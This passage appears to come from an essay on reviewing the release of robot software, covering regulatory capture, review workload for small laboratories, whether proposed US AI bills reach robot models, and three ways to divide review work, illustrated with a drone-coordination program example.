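For high-risk repositories, users might have to prove their identity through a trusted source and state what they intend to do. In the United States, these requirements can bring the files back under export rules, so the societies would need legal advice before recommending them. The societies would also need evidence about which robots people misuse. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that an IEEE committee could collect documented cases.

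Finally, Righetti and Boulanin call for red lines, uses that the field agrees to reject. Individuals and companies could start by writing their own limits into licences. Agreement will be hard. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain divided, although they adopted some general principles in 2019. Red lines that the field sets for itself could apply across borders, but Righetti and Boulanin concede that they might not give a strong enough legal basis for holding violators to account. The 2022 pledge against weaponising robots has the same weakness.

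### Capture, workload and displacement

A review system gives power to whoever runs it. Large companies could push for categories that treat every downloadable model as high-risk and every hosted model as safe, which would benefit firms that sell hosted models. AI companies already try to shape the rules for their own products. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

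Governments can misuse review too. In November, AIBS (2026), an association for the biological sciences, joined 70 other organisations in asking Congress to block a proposed White House budget office regulation and protect NIH grants from political interference. Their letter is about interference they foresee, but it is still a reason for caution about letting funders decide alone. The July pathogen policy provides some useful protection by requiring the review body to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly on its recommendations each year.

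Small laboratories have a different worry, which is the time that reviews would take. If a full review takes 15 hours and a laboratory makes 20 releases a year, reviewing them all would take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. A large company could absorb this easily, but a group of five people could not. If every release instead started with a half-hour checklist, and only two needed a full review, the total would fall to 40 hours. Most robot software does not need committee review, so a sensible system has to clear routine releases quickly.

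Review may also lead authors to avoid it by using another website, private funding or a partner in a country with looser rules. This objection is serious for ordinary walking controllers, which many groups can produce, but weaker for an unusual program that few others could write soon. Academics need the leading conferences for their careers, so a conference rule would influence them even if they could post the code anywhere. The rule would have little effect on a company that publishes mainly to attract customers.

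### Whether the new American AI bills reach robot models

Congress is considering stronger government review of advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

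The bills appear unlikely to cover the invented laboratory. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, his co-sponsor Scott Franklin said that it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had published an earlier draft in June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. That draft defined large frontier developers as those with over $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to a news report on ArcaMax.

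A revenue limit alone would not settle the question, because some large universities take in more than $500 million a year, as do NVIDIA and Google. The answer depends mainly on whether a robot model counts as frontier AI. A definition based on the computing power used in training would probably exclude a model the size of GR00T N1.7, as the 2025 export rule would have. It would be much more likely to include GPT-6 Astra, a general model that can also control robots. Roboticists should therefore look first at the definitions in section 2 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced, and check them again in the revised bill. For now, a laboratory cannot expect these proposals to provide a reviewer for its releases.

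### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is laboratory-led review. Authors fill in a short checklist, and a university committee with at least one outside member examines anything the checklist flags and publishes its reasons. This is quick and cheap, and it involves the people who understand the files. However, the university itself benefits from publication, and its committee has no access to secret intelligence and no influence over other laboratories.

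A shared panel would be more independent than a laboratory's own committee. A professional society would define the risk categories, conferences and repositories would ask authors to state a category, and outside experts would review high-risk items. Small laboratories would not need to set up committees, and similar releases would get similar treatment in different countries. But the field would have to build and fund the panel, protect it from company influence and persuade the main conferences and repositories to take part, and the panel still could not stop anyone from publishing elsewhere.

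The third possibility is a government objection system. A laboratory could publish a high-risk item unless an agency objected within a fixed period and the objection met the conditions for an override. An agency can use secret intelligence and issue a binding order, but the H5N1 case shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a decision based on confidential evidence. Officials might also object too often, since the public would blame them for an attack but not for a delayed paper. In the United States, applying the system to unclassified research would probably require a new law.

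Suppose the student who wrote the coordination program wants to publish its source code, and a colleague objects that armed groups could use it to direct drones. The laboratory tests the program and finds that one operator can control twice as many simulated drones with it as with the best public software. The table shows the next steps in the dispute. Its time limits are invented, except for the 90-day limit, which matches the pathogen policy.

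| Step | Laboratory-led review | Shared panel | Government objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Reports the drone risk on the checklist | Labels the source code high-risk | Notifies the agency before release |
| Review | University committee, two weeks | Three outside experts, six weeks | Agency officials, up to 90 days |
| Possible decision | Publish the paper, host the program and hold back the code | The same, with a date to reconsider the code | Order against releasing the code for six months |
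| Appeal | Senior official from another part of the university | Three new experts | Separate officials in the agency, then a court |
| Remaining gap | The student could move and write a new version | The laboratory could post the code on its own site | A foreign group could publish an equivalent |

Laboratory-led review is enough for the walking controller, the manipulation model and the dataset, unless tests reveal a surprising new ability. The coordination program would benefit from review by a shared panel, because the student and the university both want credit for the program. Until such a panel exists, the university could ask two or three outside experts to fill that role. A government objection makes most sense when an agency has evidence nobody else has, such as evidence that a particular group is trying to obtain this kind of software.

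Every reviewer should have a deadline, after which the laboratory may publish. Otherwise a busy panel or a cautious agency could block a release by not answering. An agency might get around the deadline by objecting to everything on the last day, so it should have to present evidence for its objections, in private to a judge if necessary.
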